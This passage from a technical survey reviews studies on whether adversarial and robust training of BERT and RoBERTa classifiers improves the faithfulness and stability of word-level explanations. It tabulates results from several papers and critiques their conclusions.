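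Repeating the test without mask tokens would help explain the masked model's advantage. If the advantage disappeared, familiarity with masks would be the likely cause. Deleting words instead of masking them is awkward because it shifts the remaining text across the boundaries of the encoder's 128-token segments. Blocking all attention to the words, in the encoder and in the final layer, avoids this shift.

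### Synonym attacks on sentiment classifiers

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on original and altered texts together, rather than adding noise to the embeddings. Their attack, A2T, ranks the words of a text by gradient and replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. A variant, A2T-MLM, uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the context.

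Yoo and Qi checked that this worked. On IMDB movie reviews, A2T succeeded against 42.9% of texts with ordinary BERT and 12.7% with BERT trained on A2T. They then explained the predictions with LIME, deleted up to ten of the highest-ranked words and averaged the drop in confidence. Higher scores are better:

| Dataset | BERT, standard | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
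|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Short movie reviews | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | −1.09 | −1.01 | −1.13 |

Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T makes models more interpretable. Only the gain for BERT on IMDB is large, and they don't report how much results varied across their three seeds. Training with A2T-MLM also made BERT more resistant to both the A2T and A2T-MLM attacks on all three datasets, but its interpretability score fell on two of them, so robustness alone doesn't predict the score.

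The RoBERTa scores are too strange to support any conclusion. RoBERTa classified 87.5% of the short reviews correctly, so it must have used some of their words, but deleting the words LIME ranked highest had almost no effect. The explanations or the test were probably faulty. Yoo and Qi suggest instead that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT.

### Robust training with guided attention

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) combined robust training with a loss on attention. The robust training consisted of a gradient penalty and a form of adversarial training that kept predictions stable under embedding noise. The loss on attention, called explanation-guided training, pulled a BERT classifier's attention towards its own Integrated Gradients scores. The gradient penalty had a weight of 0.01, a thousand times the weight used in medical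 coding.

In a robustness test, an attack that altered names and other details in IMDB reviews succeeded on 3.2% of texts, compared with 11.7% for ordinary BERT.

Their ablation on SST, a set of movie-review sentences, separates the two parts. They reverse sufficiency, so higher is better for both measures here.

| Training | Macro F1, % | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: attention | Sufficiency: input times gradient | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: input times gradient |
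|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Robust only | 85.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Explanation-guided only | 90.6 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Both | 89.7 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

With robust training alone, input times gradient's lead over a random ranking grew from 0.02 to 0.22 on sufficiency and from 0.07 to 0.23 on comprehensiveness. This is the best evidence that robust training can improve gradient-based explanations. Attention gained much less, as one would expect if robust training mainly made the model less curved.

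The result is fragile, though. The robust-only model lost about five points of F1, and its F1 varied a lot between runs. The sufficiency of input times gradient fell from 0.42 under explanation-guided training alone to 0.33 when only the gradient penalty was added, and to 0.40 when only adversarial training was added. Li, He and colleagues suggest that the two robust methods interact or that the results are noisy.

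On other datasets, some of the apparent improvement did not come from better explanations, because a random ranking of the words improved too. For Amazon grocery reviews, the full method raised the sufficiency of input times gradient from 0.28 to 0.54 and that of the random ranking from 0.25 to 0.55. The trained model evidently kept its prediction when given any small part of a review.

On the three datasets of movie and Yelp reviews, input times gradient's lead over random words on sufficiency grew by 0.16 or 0.17. On the three sets of Amazon reviews, the change ranged from −0.04 to 0.05. A larger lead could come from a model relying on fewer words, because that would also change the best possible score. Edin and colleagues question the conclusions of both this study and Yoo and Qi's for that reason.

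### Thirty-two adversarially trained models

In the broadest test, Crothers and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets against four attacks, which gave 32 models. Two of the attacks swap words and two mainly alter characters. Half of each training set was adversarial text. They measured fidelity on clean texts in the same way as for the ordinary models, so a higher score again means the prediction changed after fewer replacements.

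| Dataset | BERT, standard | BERT, four adversarial models | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, four adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity, but their results differ by dataset. Fidelity rose for all 16 toxic-comment models, often by a large amount. Among the other models, it rose for 7 and fell for 9, and no change exceeded four points.

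The large gains in fidelity probably have little to do with better explanations. On Civil Comments, ordinary BERT's prediction stayed the same on 88% of texts no matter how many words were replaced with placeholders. One adversarially trained version has a fidelity of 80.5, which means that an average of 19.5% of the words were replaced before its prediction changed. Texts whose prediction never changes count as 100% replaced, so such texts can make up at most 19.5% of the total for this version. The training must have changed how BERT classifies comments full of placeholders, perhaps by teaching it to associate strange wording with toxicity.

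High fidelity can indicate that a prediction is fragile. For ordinary BERT on movie reviews, fidelity was 49.1 on clean texts but 87.9 on texts altered by a successful synonym attack. The wrong predictions depended on a few substituted words, and masking those words quickly reversed them. Robust training is meant to prevent predictions from depending on so few words, so successful training could lower fidelity without making the explanations less accurate.

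The three studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. All three found higher scores on some datasets after robust training, but none can show how much of the increase came from better explanations. The random rankings in Li, He and colleagues' study are the best partial check. They provide stronger evidence of improved gradient explanations for movie and Yelp reviews than for Amazon reviews.

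### Stable explanations

Robustness can also refer to the explanation itself. An explanation is stable if it stays about the same when the text changes slightly or when someone retrains the model with another seed. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the first five words of a record would be stable but give a coder no information about the model.

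A model with stable predictions can have unstable explanations. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced a few words in short texts to change the explanation while keeping the predicted class. RoBERTa's predictions were much more robust than those of DistilBERT, a smaller model, but the attack could shift the explanations of both. In one example, replacing "charming" with "alluring" changed the word scores but left RoBERTa's confidence at 1.00.

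*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* points out that ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to make the same correct prediction on an original text and its altered copy, without checking whether the model reaches both predictions in the same way.

Li, He and colleagues found more stable explanations after their combined training. They trained four models that differed only in their random starting points and compared the top quarter of words in each explanation. The average overlap, measured as shared words divided by all words in either set, rose from 0.36 to 0.49, compared with about 0.14 for two random selections. They take the increase as a sign that more faithful explanations are also more robust, but the four models may just have learned to use more similar words.

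Stability can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a medical coding model relies on the word "hypertension" when a note contains it, but doesn't recognize the abbreviation "HTN" and relies on the drug name "lisinopril" instead. Replacing "hypertension" with "HTN" leaves the diagnosis and the suggested code unchanged, but a faithful explanation should now highlight "lisinopril" rather than the diagnosis. An explanation that highlighted "HTN" would look more stable but would be wrong.

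A stability test should therefore check the model as well as the explanation. This means masking the diagnosis and the drug separately in each version of the note and recording how far the output for I10 falls. If the model relies on a different word after the change, the explanation should change too. If "hypertension" and "HTN" matter equally in their respective versions and "lisinopril" matters in neither, a large shift in attribution towards the drug would be an error in the attribution method.
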